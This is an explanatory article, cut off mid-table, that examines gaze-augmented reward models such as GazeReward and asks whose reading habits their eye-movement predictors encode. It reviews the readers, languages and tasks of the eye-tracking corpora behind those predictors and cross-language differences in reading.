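# Whose reading is encoded when AI feedback is modelled on eye movements

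## How predicted eye movements enter a reward model

Gaze-augmented reward modelling trains language models using information about both which answers people prefer and how people read. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The gaze-augmented version also gives the reward model an estimate of where a person's eyes would pause in each answer, for how long, and which words they would skip. The estimate comes from a small program that researchers trained beforehand on recordings of people reading English, so no one has to read the answer to produce it.

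Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to contest a parking fine, and the training procedure scores two draft answers. One contains the word "notwithstanding". The program estimates how long a reader would look at that word and uses the estimate in the score. A solicitor might hardly pause there, while someone who learned English at thirty might stop and go back. The estimate therefore reflects how a particular person, or some blend of people, reads. This leaves open whose reading it is, and whether it matters that the same reading is assumed for every user.

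*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, the first reward model with eye-movement features, and later groups have reused or extended its design. The experiments use open models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small next to commercial chatbots. The concern is therefore mostly about what the technique would do if developers adopted it.

### What an eye tracker records

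When people read, their eyes pause on one spot, jump to another, and pause again. Psychologists call the pauses fixations and the jumps saccades. Readers take in visual information only during fixations, as Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues explain in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025). Some saccades go back to words the reader has already passed.

An eye tracker records a long list of positions and times. From the fixations, researchers compute numbers for each word, called reading measures. Five of them recur in the work on reward models, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Someone reads "The committee rejected the amendment after lunch". The reader's eyes rest on "amendment" for 220 milliseconds, jump back to "rejected" for 180, return to "amendment" for 250, and then move on to "after" without going back again.

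| Reading measure | Definition | Value for "amendment" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on the word | 220 ms |
| Go-past time | All fixation time from first landing on the word until the eyes move to the right of it, detours included | 650 ms |
| Total reading time | Summed duration of all fixations on the word | 470 ms |
| Number of fixations | Count of fixations on the word | 2 |
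| Proportion of readers fixating | Share of readers who looked at the word at all | 0.75, if 9 of 12 readers did |

Unlike the other measures, the proportion of readers who fixate a word describes a group rather than a single reader. Averaging it over all the words of a text and subtracting the result from 1 gives the group's mean skipping rate. A reader's skipping rate is the share of words they never fixate.

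The case for using eye movements to model which answers people prefer goes back to a 1980 paper by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. They proposed what is now called the eye-mind assumption, that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. If that is right, looking times are a running record of mental effort. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite the 1980 paper to make this link in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. They point out that an ordinary preference label records which answer a person chose, but not how the person reached that choice.

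Taken strictly, the assumption is too strong, because people also process words they are not looking at. The perceptual span is the stretch of text around a fixation from which a reader takes in useful information. In left-to-right reading, it runs about 3 to 4 letter spaces to the left of the fixation and 14 to 15 to the right, according to the reading research that Lee and colleagues review. A reader can therefore take in a short word without fixating it.

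How long people look at a word is also a loose guide to its difficulty. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 38 university students reading machine-written passages. The time spent on each word correlated positively with its surprisal, a standard measure of how unexpected a word is given the words before it. Theory predicts a positive correlation, but this one was only 0.072. The researchers attribute its weakness to other influences on reading, including individual differences and readers' strategies and tasks.

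More looking can also mean different things. In the same study, the estimated chance that a passage held the top rating in MT-Bench, a public set of human judgements on chatbot answers, fell from 0.68 to 0.30 as total fixation time rose across its range. It rose from 0.28 to 0.79 as backward saccades became more frequent. People may linger on a sentence because it is muddled, or go back to it because it is worth rereading.

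This does not prevent a reward model from using reading measures. The measures only have to vary with something that raters care about, and the model can learn from the raters' choices whether a long look counts for or against an answer. The methods below depend on this requirement rather than on the eye-mind assumption, which is much stronger.

### From preference pairs to a reward

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one of which people rated higher. For GazeReward, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took their pairs from two public datasets. OASST1 contains assistant-style conversations that more than 13,500 volunteers worldwide wrote and ranked in 35 languages. The team used the two responses to each prompt that were ranked furthest apart, and kept only the English data because the available gaze predictors had been trained only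 on English. That left 6,567 training examples. HelpSteer2 was already in English, and the team treated the response with the higher helpfulness score as the preferred one.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward *r*. To connect that number with people's choices, the field uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

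P(people prefer A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

Dividing through by exp(*r*(A)) leaves a formula that depends only on the gap *r*(A) − *r*(B). A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the responses people actually chose. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower, in which case training adjusts the model more.

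Adding the same amount to the rewards of both responses does not change the predicted preference. If every simulated reader were slower, and this raised every reward by half a point, the predicted preferences would stay the same. Predicted gaze therefore affects a preference only when it changes the difference between the two responses' rewards.

The trained reward model then stands in for the human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to favour responses that score well. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses or to generate more preference data. In each case, the score shapes what the chatbot says. A model's alignment target is what its training pushes it towards, whatever its designers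 intended. If one group's reading habits affect the score, that influence is part of the target.

### GazeReward, step by step

GazeReward leaves the formula and the loss alone. It changes what goes into the reward model.

The text of a prompt and response goes to the reward model as usual, and also to a gaze predictor, a model that predicts the reading measures a human reader would produce. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two existing predictors. The smaller one, by Xinting Huang and Nora Hollenstein, has 17.5 million parameters and predicts only total reading time. The larger one, by Bai Li and Frank Rudzicz, has 125 million and predicts all five measures by adding an output layer to the language model RoBERTa. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so longer texts pass through it in windows that overlap by 50 tokens. Each predictor had learned from eye-movement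 recordings of between several dozen and a little over a hundred people.

The predicted reading times have to be remapped before they enter the reward model, because the predictor and the reward model use different tokenizers, the components that cut words into tokens. In the team's example, one tokenizer cuts "astrophotography" into three pieces, and the smaller predictor assigns them total reading times of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16. The other tokenizer cuts the word into five pieces, so the team adds up the three values and divides the sum equally, giving each piece 6.58. The larger predictor puts a word's whole value on its first piece, so the first of the five gets 24.53 and the other four get zero. The reward model therefore receives five equal values for the word in one case and a single value followed by zeros in the other, and both patterns come from the way values are assigned to tokens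 rather than from anyone's eye movements. Special tokens that mark the turns of the conversation also get zero.

The reading measures are one, two or five numbers per token, while the reward model represents each token as a vector with thousands of entries. A small neural network, the projector, therefore expands the measures to 128 numbers and then to the full width of the reward model's vectors, producing a gaze embedding for every token.

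These embeddings can be combined with the text in two ways. GazeConcat places the gaze embeddings before the text as a separate sequence, between a start marker and an end marker. GazeAdd adds each token's gaze embedding to its text embedding, number by number. This requires exactly one gaze vector per text token, so GazeAdd depends on the remapping. The team could not do the remapping for Mistral 7B, whose tokenizer lacked some functions at the time, so they tested that model only with GazeConcat.

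The combined sequence goes into a pretrained language model (Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version, or Mistral 7B). In this model, a new layer that outputs a single number, the reward, replaces the layer that normally predicts the next word.

Which parts of this learn from the preference pairs?

| Component | Size | Does preference training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze predictor | 17.5 or 125 million parameters | No |
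| Projector | 0.53 million parameters | Yes |
| Body of the language model | 7 or 8 billion parameters | Only through small add-on matrices, called adapters |
| Layer that turns tokens into vectors | Part of the language model | Yes |
| Output layer that gives the reward | One layer | Yes, from scratch |

The gaze predictor is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the model that uses its output trains. Preference data can change how the rest of the system interprets a long look at "notwithstanding", but they cannot correct the predicted length or location of that look, even if the raters who ranked the responses read quite unlike the people in the original recordings. The predictor also takes only text as input, with no information about who is reading, so it predicts the same eye movements for a rater in Jakarta as for one in Leeds.

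The predictor computes the reading measures from the text, which the reward model already has, so the gaze features add no new information about a response. They do provide a hint about which words tend to hold readers' attention, which a model with a few thousand training pairs might not work out unaided. The reward model can use the hint, reverse its sign or learn to ignore it. A badly chosen reader could therefore do less harm than the architecture suggests, though experiments would be needed to show how much less.

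Lee and colleagues extended GazeReward, keeping its design and the frozen smaller predictor, but spreading each token's total reading time over its neighbours before the projector to mimic the perceptual span. The spread follows a bell curve with separate widths to the left and right, which both start at 1 token and train together with the reward model. In the GazeConcat version with Llama 3 8B, the final widths averaged 0.80 to the left and 3.47 to the right over six runs, though they varied a good deal between runs. This asymmetry resembles that of human readers of English, but it arose because it helped to predict the raters' choices, and the widths were not fitted to eye recordings. Training did not change the underlying total reading times.

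### Why predictions stand in for recordings

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues give three reasons for not recording the raters' own eyes, which would be more direct. Precise eye trackers are expensive, and recordings of people's eyes raise privacy concerns. The third reason, probably the decisive one, is that gaze is unavailable at the time of use. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot continuously produces new responses, and the reward model must score each one even though nobody has read it.

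Scale is another reason to predict eye movements rather than record them. The OASST-ETC project recorded 24 readers in a laboratory as they compared chatbot responses, using material from 360 prompts, while GazeReward needed simulated readings for thousands of pairs. Recording outside the laboratory is becoming more practical, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) introduced a dataset of mouse and gaze traces from multi-turn conversations, along with the website code for collecting more. But recording real users still yields no gaze data for a response that no user has read, so some form of prediction is hard to avoid.

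Predicting eye movements requires choosing whose eye movements to predict. The GazeReward paper recommends eye tracking in its introduction because, unlike questionnaires and annotation, it "does not suffer from human biases", but cautions in its impact statement that gaze predictors inevitably reflect aspects of their training data. Both claims can be true if they refer to different biases. Eye tracking may well avoid some distortions of self-report, since a reader cannot easily fake a 220-millisecond fixation to please an experimenter, but it does not prevent researchers from recording an unrepresentative set of readers.

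### Other routes from gaze to alignment

Three other lines of work use gaze at different points in alignment, and the simulated or recorded reader influences each in a different way.

Two of the studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking data in this way to steer the sentiment of generated text. In GazeReward, human raters choose the better response and gaze is an extra clue to their decision, but here gaze helps to produce the ranking itself. The readers are therefore in effect the raters, and there is no independent vote to correct them. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that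 the approach is specific to one task and dataset. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) took a similar approach with brain signals instead of gaze, using recordings of 12 people who read about 400 sentences from film reviews.

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, kept ordinary preference pairs and added a term to the DPO loss. Their task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with 153 pairs of sentences and eye recordings from 38 readers. For each pair, *h*₁ and *h*₀ are the language model's internal vectors for the good and the faulty sentence, and *g*₁ and *g*₀ are lists of eye-movement measures from people who read them. The extra term is

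gaze loss = cos(*h*₁, *h*₀) × ‖*g*₁ − *g*₀‖.

The loss multiplies the cosine similarity between the model's representations of two sentences by the distance between their gaze records. It is large when people read the sentences very differently but the model represents them almost identically, which puts the cosine near 1. Training reduces the loss by pulling the two representations apart. Some runs added 30 more pairs with synthetic eye movements.

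This design treats readers as individuals, whereas GazeReward uses a single composite. However, each participant saw only one sentence of a pair, so *g*₁ and *g*₀ always come from two different people. The distance between the records therefore mixes the effect of the bad grammar with the difference between the two readers. A fast reader and a slow one can produce a large distance over a trivial error, and the loss does not separate the two causes. Bondar and colleagues drew 20 such combinations for every pair, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

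Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tested two ideas inside full RLHF training. One was to plug in a reward model of the GazeReward type. The other, GazeDistrib, leaves the reward model untouched and changes how its verdict reaches the chatbot. Normally a whole response earns one number, and the chatbot gets little guidance about which words deserved it. GazeDistrib divides the reward *R* among the tokens according to their predicted total reading times *t*:

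*r*ᵢ = *R* × exp(*t*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t*ⱼ).

The shares add up to *R*, so the simulated reader affects only which words get the credit or blame, not the response's overall score. These are mostly content words. When Galliamov and colleagues averaged the predicted gaze by part of speech over the prompts of the OASST2 dataset, verbs averaged 0.27 and nouns 0.23, against 0.04 for determiners such as "the" and 0.01 for "to". Their main finding was about training speed. They again froze the gaze predictors and dropped all non-English text.

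The exponential makes this formula sensitive to reading speed. If three tokens have predicted times of 1, 2 and 3 in the predictor's units, their shares of the reward are 9%, 24% and 67%. A reader who takes twice as long, with times of 2, 4 and 6, spends the same proportion of time on each token, yet the shares become 2%, 12% and 87%. Slower groups of readers would therefore concentrate the credit on fewer words if the differences in speed reach the formula, which depends on how the predictor's makers scaled their data.

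### The argument in five premises

All these methods apply some people's reading patterns to everyone's chatbot. An argument against doing this needs several steps, which are worth writing out because a person could accept most of them and still reject the conclusion.

1. The readers whose recordings trained the gaze predictors are few and alike.
2. Other people read differently, and the differences show up in reading measures. They may follow from the language or script, or from belonging to a reader group, meaning people who share a trait that may affect reading, such as first language, expertise or dyslexia.
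3. These differences survive modelling. After all the averaging, scaling and fitting, a predictor trained on another group would give noticeably different output for the same text.
4. Different output moves the reward, by enough to change which responses score well or which words get credit.
5. A reward that one group's reading has shaped wrongs or disadvantages the people whose reading is missing from it.

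The argument depends on all of these claims, so a defender of the current practice needs to refute only one. Published recordings can largely settle who the readers were and how much other people differ from them. The claims about predictors and rewards need experiments that change the readers and keep the rest of the system fixed. Even a clear result would not settle whether anyone has a complaint, because that depends on what developers owe to users whose eye movements they never recorded.

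## Who was recorded, in which languages and doing what

The premise that the readers are few and alike concerns the people recorded in five eye-tracking corpora, published sets of texts with recordings of people's eye movements as they read them. The smaller of GazeReward's two gaze predictors, by Huang and Hollenstein, was trained on Dundee, GECO, ZuCo 1 and ZuCo 2. The larger one, by Li and Rudzicz, was trained on ZuCo 1, ZuCo 2 and Provo. The corpora were published between 2003 and 2020, and none of their texts is a chatbot's answer.

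### The five corpora

The details below come from three papers. Cop, Dirix and colleagues describe their own corpus in *Presenting GECO*. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Longer Fixations, More Computation*, summarise the four corpora behind their own predictor. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, survey all such datasets and keep an online table up to date. A dash means the survey lists no age.

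| Corpus | Readers of English | Age | Text | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 10 native speakers | – | 20 articles from *The Independent*, about 58,600 tokens | Ordinary reading |
| GECO | 14 monolingual British students; 19 Dutch-English bilingual students, who read half the book in English | Means 21.8 and 21.2 | A whole Agatha Christie novel, about 54,400 words | Silent reading, with questions after each chapter |
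| ZuCo 1 | 12 native speakers | Mean 38 | 400 sentences from film reviews, 707 from Wikipedia biographies | Ordinary reading, plus an annotation task |
| ZuCo 2 | 18 native speakers | Mean 34 | 739 sentences from Wikipedia | Ordinary reading for 349 sentences, annotation for 390 |
| Provo | 84 | – | 55 short passages, about 2,700 words | Passage reading |

GECO has the fullest description of its readers. The monolinguals were undergraduates at the University of Southampton and the bilinguals were at Ghent University. All 33 were psychology students who took part for course credit or money. They were 18 to 36 years old, and the team matched the two groups on age and education. Each person read *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* in four sessions of an hour and a half.

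### Counting the readers behind each predictor

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list the number of people in each corpus, and their figures for the Huang–Hollenstein predictor add up to 73. Two of the entries are misleading. They give 20 readers for Dundee, but ten of these were French speakers who read French, and the predictor learned only from English. They give 23 for GECO, but its makers and the 2026 survey both report 33. The figure of 23 is not the number of monolinguals, bilinguals or both combined. The same row lists 2,449 sentences, which is also the number of English sentences that ten of the bilinguals read, so the entry may describe only part of the corpus.

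It is unclear which GECO readers the predictor learned from. Huang and Hollenstein also wrote *Longer Fixations, More Computation* with two other researchers. That paper appeared in the same year, used the same four corpora and prepared the data in much the same way, and it included only the native English speakers from GECO. If Huang and Hollenstein did the same for the predictor that GazeReward uses, which seems likely, it learned from 54 people.

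| Corpus | As listed for GazeReward | Native readers of English only | With GECO's bilinguals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| GECO | 23 | 14 | 33 |
| ZuCo 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ZuCo 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 73 | 54 | 73 |

If the predictor also learned from the bilinguals' English reading, the published total of 73 would be right, but only because it counts ten readers too many for Dundee and ten too few for GECO. The 54 is also uncertain by one, because Cop and colleagues report fourteen monolinguals but list six men and seven women.

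The Li–Rudzicz predictor draws on data from 12 + 18 + 84 = 114 people. Both totals assume that nobody took part in both ZuCo recordings. Both predictors use data from the same 30 ZuCo readers, so GazeReward's success with either one is not evidence from two separate sets of people.

Headcounts also don't show how unevenly the readers contribute. A predictor learns from words, each with a reading time averaged over everyone who read it, so a few people who read a long text can influence it more than many who read a short one. Dundee and GECO together supply about 113,000 words of English. ZuCo 1 has 21,629 words, and the part of ZuCo 2 that people read normally has 6,828, so at least 80% of the words available to the Huang–Hollenstein predictor come from Dundee and GECO. If it used only native readers, the reading times for those words come from 24 people, 14 of them psychology students who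 read one detective story from 1920.

The Li–Rudzicz predictor has the opposite imbalance. Provo provides 84 of its 114 readers (nearly three quarters) but only about 2,700 words of its training text (about a seventh), while ZuCo provides some 15,700. Li and Rudzicz trained their model in several stages, so these proportions do not directly measure each corpus's influence, but most of the training words were read by far fewer than 114 people.

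### Whether a small group is a problem in itself

Fourteen people sounds like too few to learn anything from. For some purposes it is enough, and GECO contains a test of this. Cop and colleagues split the monolinguals into two halves, averaged each half's reading times for every word, and checked how well the two sets of averages agreed. They then corrected for the fact that half a group gives noisier averages than a whole one, using the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r* is the correlation between the halves, the estimated reliability of the full group's averages is

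2*r* / (1 + *r*).

For total reading time, the measure that the Huang–Hollenstein predictor outputs, the corrected figure was 0.907. This implies that the two halves correlated at about 0.83, although each contained only around seven people. Another fourteen Southampton psychology students would therefore have changed the average total reading time of most words only slightly. First fixation duration, which the Li–Rudzicz predictor also outputs, was much less stable, with a corrected figure of 0.649.

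So the small number of readers is less of a problem than it first appears, at least for total reading time. But this kind of reliability only shows what would happen if researchers drew more people from the same pool. Two groups of students could agree almost perfectly and both differ from pensioners, or from people who learned English at work. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on the claim that the readers are alike.

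### How alike the readers were

The readers were very alike in first language. Huang and colleagues used only native speakers of English, and the ZuCo readers, whose data both predictors use, were native speakers too. If the Huang–Hollenstein predictor was also limited to native speakers, its developers left out available recordings from the same corpus of 19 people reading the same novel in their second language. That would be a sensible way to get clean data about English reading, but it would mean that second-language readers are missing by choice.

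The GECO readers were undergraduates, but most of the ZuCo readers were well past the usual undergraduate age, with mean ages of 38 and 34 (standard deviations of 9.8 and 8.3 years). This counts against the simple claim that these models encode how undergraduates read, although there are too few ZuCo readers to represent people in their thirties and forties, let alone older people.

People with similar backgrounds can also read quite differently. GECO's monolinguals shared a university, a subject and a first language, but individual readers skipped anywhere from 22% to 52% of the words on first reading. A predictor that outputs one value per word cannot represent both the student who skipped the least and the one who skipped the most.

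The readers were few and mostly or entirely native speakers. The largest documented group among them was young people at university, but the readers as a whole varied in age and in how they read.

### What screening removes

Some of the sameness comes from deliberate selection. GECO's participants had normal or corrected vision, and none reported a language or reading impairment. Reading studies ordinarily set these requirements because dyslexia and poor sight also cause long fixations, which makes it harder to measure how word length or frequency affects a typical reader. In a sample of fourteen, one unusual person can shift the averages.

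The equipment also limits who can be recorded. Modern trackers work out where someone is looking from a camera image of the eye, so drooping eyelids, strong reflections from glasses or involuntary eye movements can make a person hard to record. Before reading, participants look at a series of known points to calibrate the software, which then matches their eye positions to places on the screen. Cop and colleagues used nine points and repeated the procedure every ten minutes. They also checked for drift at every new screen and recalibrated if the error passed half a degree. At their text size, three characters took up one degree, so the permitted error was about one and a half characters. A larger error could assign a look at "not" to the word beside it. The need for this precision favours people who can keep their heads still and whose eyes the camera can follow for long periods.

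The six hours of reading also limit who takes part. They suit people who live near a laboratory, have free afternoons and can read a novel in their first language without much trouble. Someone who finds reading exhausting is unlikely to volunteer.

For their published figures, Cop and colleagues left out fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds, which are unlikely to reflect language processing, and reading times more than 2.5 standard deviations from each reader's mean. Some of those reading times will have reflected lapses of attention or tracking errors. Others may have come from moments when a reader was stuck, which are the moments a developer might most want a chatbot to avoid causing. The released files still include the short fixations, so anyone training a predictor can choose a different cutoff.

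GECO's selection rule suited its experiment, but it becomes a problem when GECO's readers are taken to represent everyone, because the rule then determines whose difficulties count. People with dyslexia are missing from GECO because the researchers were looking for other readers, though people with dyslexia can be recorded too. *Dyslexia Eye Tracking COrpus (DECO)* extends GECO with 20 Dutch-English bilingual adults diagnosed with dyslexia, who also read an entire novel, half in each language. According to its abstract, earlier corpora covered typical reading extensively but left reading difficulties "relatively under documented".

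### Reading a novel and judging an answer

The people in these corpora also had quite a different task from the people whose preferences the reward model is meant to predict. Someone ranking chatbot answers has a question in mind and at least two answers to compare. They may skim one, check a claim in the other and go back to the first. GECO's participants read a novel, trying to follow the plot and answer a few multiple-choice questions at the end of each chapter.

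The texts differ as well. Cop and colleagues chose the novel partly because its mix of common and rare words resembled everyday language. It is easy to read, scoring 81.3 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where 100 is the easiest, and its English sentences average under 11 words. Participants read it on screen in plain paragraphs of up to 145 words, in widely spaced Courier type. ZuCo's readers saw separate sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. Neither corpus resembles an answer with headings, a numbered list and a block of code, so the predictors have to extrapolate to that kind of text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list this among GazeReward's limitations, describing the training sets as small and "not tailored to our tasks", and suggest recording people as they read model-generated responses.

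Some existing recordings come closer to a rater's work. In the annotation parts of both ZuCo corpora, people read sentences to decide how to label them. Huang and colleagues left this material out and kept only natural reading. That was the right choice if they wanted a general model of reading, but it removed the only part of their corpora in which readers had a purpose somewhat like a rater's.

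Whether that was a mistake for a reward model depends on whose reading the model is supposed to imitate. If gaze features are meant to help predict raters' choices, the relevant eye movements are the raters'. But a finished chatbot serves users, most of whom read to find something out and have no second answer to compare. Ordinary reading for comprehension is arguably closer to what they do. The papers on gaze-augmented rewards rarely separate these two aims. A 54,000-word novel is an odd substitute for either kind of reading, since few people ask a chatbot for fiction of that length.

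The reading task also raises a different kind of problem from the make-up of the sample. If everyone reads novels differently from chatbot answers, the predictor is less accurate for everyone. This is unfair only if the difference is larger for some people, for instance if second-language readers cope well with a familiar kind of story but slow down sharply over instructions. We cannot check this with these five corpora, because the only second-language readers known to be in them read the same novel.

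### The wider stock of recordings

Perhaps the makers of the two predictors simply used the datasets that were available. This can be checked against the survey by Jakobi and colleagues, which covers datasets in which people read natural or nearly natural text and leaves out experiments built around a single grammatical construction.

Its entries add up to about 80 datasets, counting each wave of a project separately, and 42 of these include English text. Chinese comes next with 16, then German with 12 and Dutch with 6. The only French recordings are in the French half of the Dundee corpus, which has ten readers recorded more than twenty years ago. For Basque, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Hebrew, Icelandic and Italian, the only recordings come from the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO).

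Coverage has grown a good deal since 2003. The survey now lists about 30 languages in 14 groups. These groups are narrower than the usual language families, because Jakobi and colleagues separate, for example, Germanic from Romance and Slavic. Six of the groups are Indo-European, so the survey covers nine families. None of the texts are in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian or Swahili, though some Arabic speakers appear as readers of English.

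The samples have grown too, though less evenly. Dundee had 20 readers across its two languages. The two waves of MECO recorded 1,189 people reading in their first language, and a Chinese dataset has 1,718 readers. But more than half of the 33 English-only datasets have fewer than 50. The GazeReward team is not alone in having trouble counting readers. For one German corpus, the survey gives 149 readers in its text and 273 in its table.

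Much of this growth came after the two predictors. CELER, a 2022 corpus of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, has 69 native readers of English and 296 second-language readers with five different first languages. OneStop, from 2025, has 360 readers. Other datasets include people whom the usual screening excludes. One English dataset includes 56 people diagnosed with autism, and another has 162 adults aged 53 to 96, about half of them patients at a memory clinic. A Danish corpus, CopCo, includes readers with dyslexia. Most of these collections are small, and several use a single text or very short passages, so they could not replace GECO as training data. Researchers could still use them to test whether a predictor's output fits people outside the original groups.

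EMTeC, also from 2025, is perhaps the most useful comparison because both its readers and its texts differ from those of the older corpora. Its 107 readers, all native English speakers, were aged 18 to 69, with a mean of 34, and read 42 short texts written by language models. The standard deviation of their ages is 13.5 years, compared with 5.6 for GECO's monolinguals. EMTeC shows that a laboratory can record a large group whose ages extend well beyond those of students, using the kind of text a reward model has to score. But its readers' first languages are no more varied than those in the corpora behind the predictors.

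The lack of better data was therefore a fairly good excuse when Li and Rudzicz built their model in 2021, but it has become weaker every year since. Later work on rewards has made little use of the newer recordings. GazeReward in 2024 and its extension by Lee and colleagues in 2026 both used the Huang–Hollenstein predictor, so data from the same readers carried over from one project to the next.

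### Why students remain common in multilingual collections

Adding languages has done little to widen the range of people recorded. *Text Reading in English as a Second Language* reports that the second-language part of MECO recorded 543 people with 12 different first languages, all of them university students. Elsewhere in the survey, the mean ages are 22.0 in a well-known corpus of Chinese sentences, 22.2 in a Portuguese corpus, 22.7 in a Turkish one, 23.8 in a Spanish one and 24.0 in a Russian one. Young adults need not be students, but averages this close across five languages would be surprising if the researchers had recruited from the general public.

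Convenience explains part of this. Precise eye trackers are in university laboratories, and students are nearby, have flexible hours and will often take part for course credit, as they did at Southampton and Ghent. One dataset in German, English and Spanish used webcams, which don't require a laboratory but are less precise, making it harder to tell which word someone is looking at.

There is also a scientific reason to recruit students. If a team compared Finnish students with Turkish factory workers and found that one group skipped more words, the difference might come from the language, but it might equally come from schooling, age or how much each group reads. Recruiting students in both countries helps isolate the effect of language by removing many of the other explanations. Cop and colleagues matched their groups on age and education for the same reason.

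That design works for comparing languages but not for representing the people who speak them. *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* brought together 16 laboratories in 15 countries and recorded 654 people in 13 languages, some of which had hardly appeared in eye-tracking research before. This greatly widened coverage, but it still comes to about 50 people per language. Samples of that size can be used to estimate how a language's typical volunteer reads, but dividing one by age, schooling and reading difficulty would leave only two or three people in some groups.

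## How reading differs across languages and writing systems

MECO sampled similar students in each language, which helps to test the premise that people outside the original recordings read differently. Across languages, the premise holds for some reading measures but only weakly for others. Readers of different languages look at very different shares of the words in a text but spend similar amounts of time on the words they do look at.

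GazeReward uses only English text, so these differences do not currently affect it. They would matter if developers applied a gaze predictor trained on English to text in other languages, for instance to use the non-English part of OASST1.

### What varies and what stays the same

Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding horizons of cross-linguistic research on reading*, describe the first wave of MECO, in which 580 people read in 13 languages: Dutch, English, Estonian, Finnish, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Norwegian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Each person read 12 short encyclopaedia-style texts in their first language, on subjects such as wine tasting and vehicle registration plates. Five were close translations from English. Someone other than the translator put most of these back into English, and the team corrected any shifts in meaning. Each laboratory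 compiled the other seven texts itself, nearly always on the same topics as the English ones and of similar length and difficulty. All the readers were university students, and all the laboratories used the same make of eye tracker.

The second wave, described in *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)*, repeated the procedure with some of the same languages and some new ones. Together, the two waves cover 21 languages, now including Chinese, Hindi and Basque.

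Siegelman and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between the 580 readers in the first wave could be explained by the language they were reading.

| Reading measure | Variation between readers explained by language |
|---|---|
| Skipping rate | 46% |
| Number of fixations on a word before first leaving it | 24% |
| Total time on a word before first leaving it | 16% |
| Total reading time | 13% |
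| First fixation duration | 5% |

The results were much the same for the translated texts and the others, so differences in content are unlikely to explain them.

Most of the variation in skipping seems to come from word length. Korean words in the texts averaged 2.9 characters and Finnish words 7.8. Korean readers had an estimated 29% chance of skipping a word of average length for their language, and Finnish readers had a 6% chance. Finnish readers skip more than 6% of words overall because they skip short words much more often. Across the 13 languages, this estimate correlated with average word length at −0.88. Readers also skipped longer words less often within each language, and each extra character reduced skipping by a roughly similar amount across languages.

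This similarity weakens the premise. If Finnish and Korean readers respond to word length in much the same way, they may be following a common rule and getting different results because the words are different. A gaze predictor takes text as its input, so one that had learned the rule from English might make reasonable guesses about Finnish by applying it to the longer words. Siegelman and colleagues suggest that a person equally good at all 13 languages would likewise adapt to each mainly by skipping more or fewer words.

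This argument has limits. Many ordinary Finnish words are longer than almost any word in an English novel, so the predictor would be working far outside most of its training data. Korean words are short partly because the researchers counted each block, which usually combines two or three letters, as one character.

The 46% may also include effects that have nothing to do with language. In the first wave a single laboratory recorded each language, so any peculiarity of its students or procedures counts as a difference between languages. The Norwegian readers skipped more words than most and made shorter fixations, and they answered only 65% of the questions on the translated texts correctly. The team suspected that they had read superficially, which may reflect that group rather than the Norwegian language. Since the second wave, five languages have samples from more than one laboratory,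 which will help researchers separate the effects of laboratory and language.

Even if language accounts for the whole 46%, more than half of the variation in skipping is between people reading the same language. For total reading time, that share is 87%. Both shares would probably be higher in a sample that included people other than students.

### Whether the same meaning takes the same time

Eye movements could differ between languages while the overall effort of reading stays the same. The psychologist Ram Frost argued in 2012 that models of reading should describe mental operations common to all writing systems, and Max Coltheart and Stephen Crain replied that reading has no universals. In *Universality in eye movements and reading* (2016), Liversedge, Drieghe and colleagues drew a testable prediction from Frost's view. If the underlying operations are the same, people should need about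 the same time to extract the same meaning, whatever their script.

The researchers chose three very different written languages. Chinese packs meaning into dense characters, Finnish spreads it over long words with many endings, and English falls in between. They translated short texts on topics such as sugar and wind energy back and forth until the versions matched. They then compared whole sentences, because words do not correspond one to one across the three languages.

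The analysis covered 59 students, about 20 per language. They took an average of 3,428 milliseconds to read a sentence in Chinese, 3,093 in English and 3,063 in Finnish, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the times are equal, because a study this small can easily miss a real difference. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert called the study "severely underpowered".

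Liversedge, Olkoniemi and colleagues (2024) repeated the study under the same main title, with at least 80 new readers in each language. The table gives the results for the original and new readers combined.

| | Chinese | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
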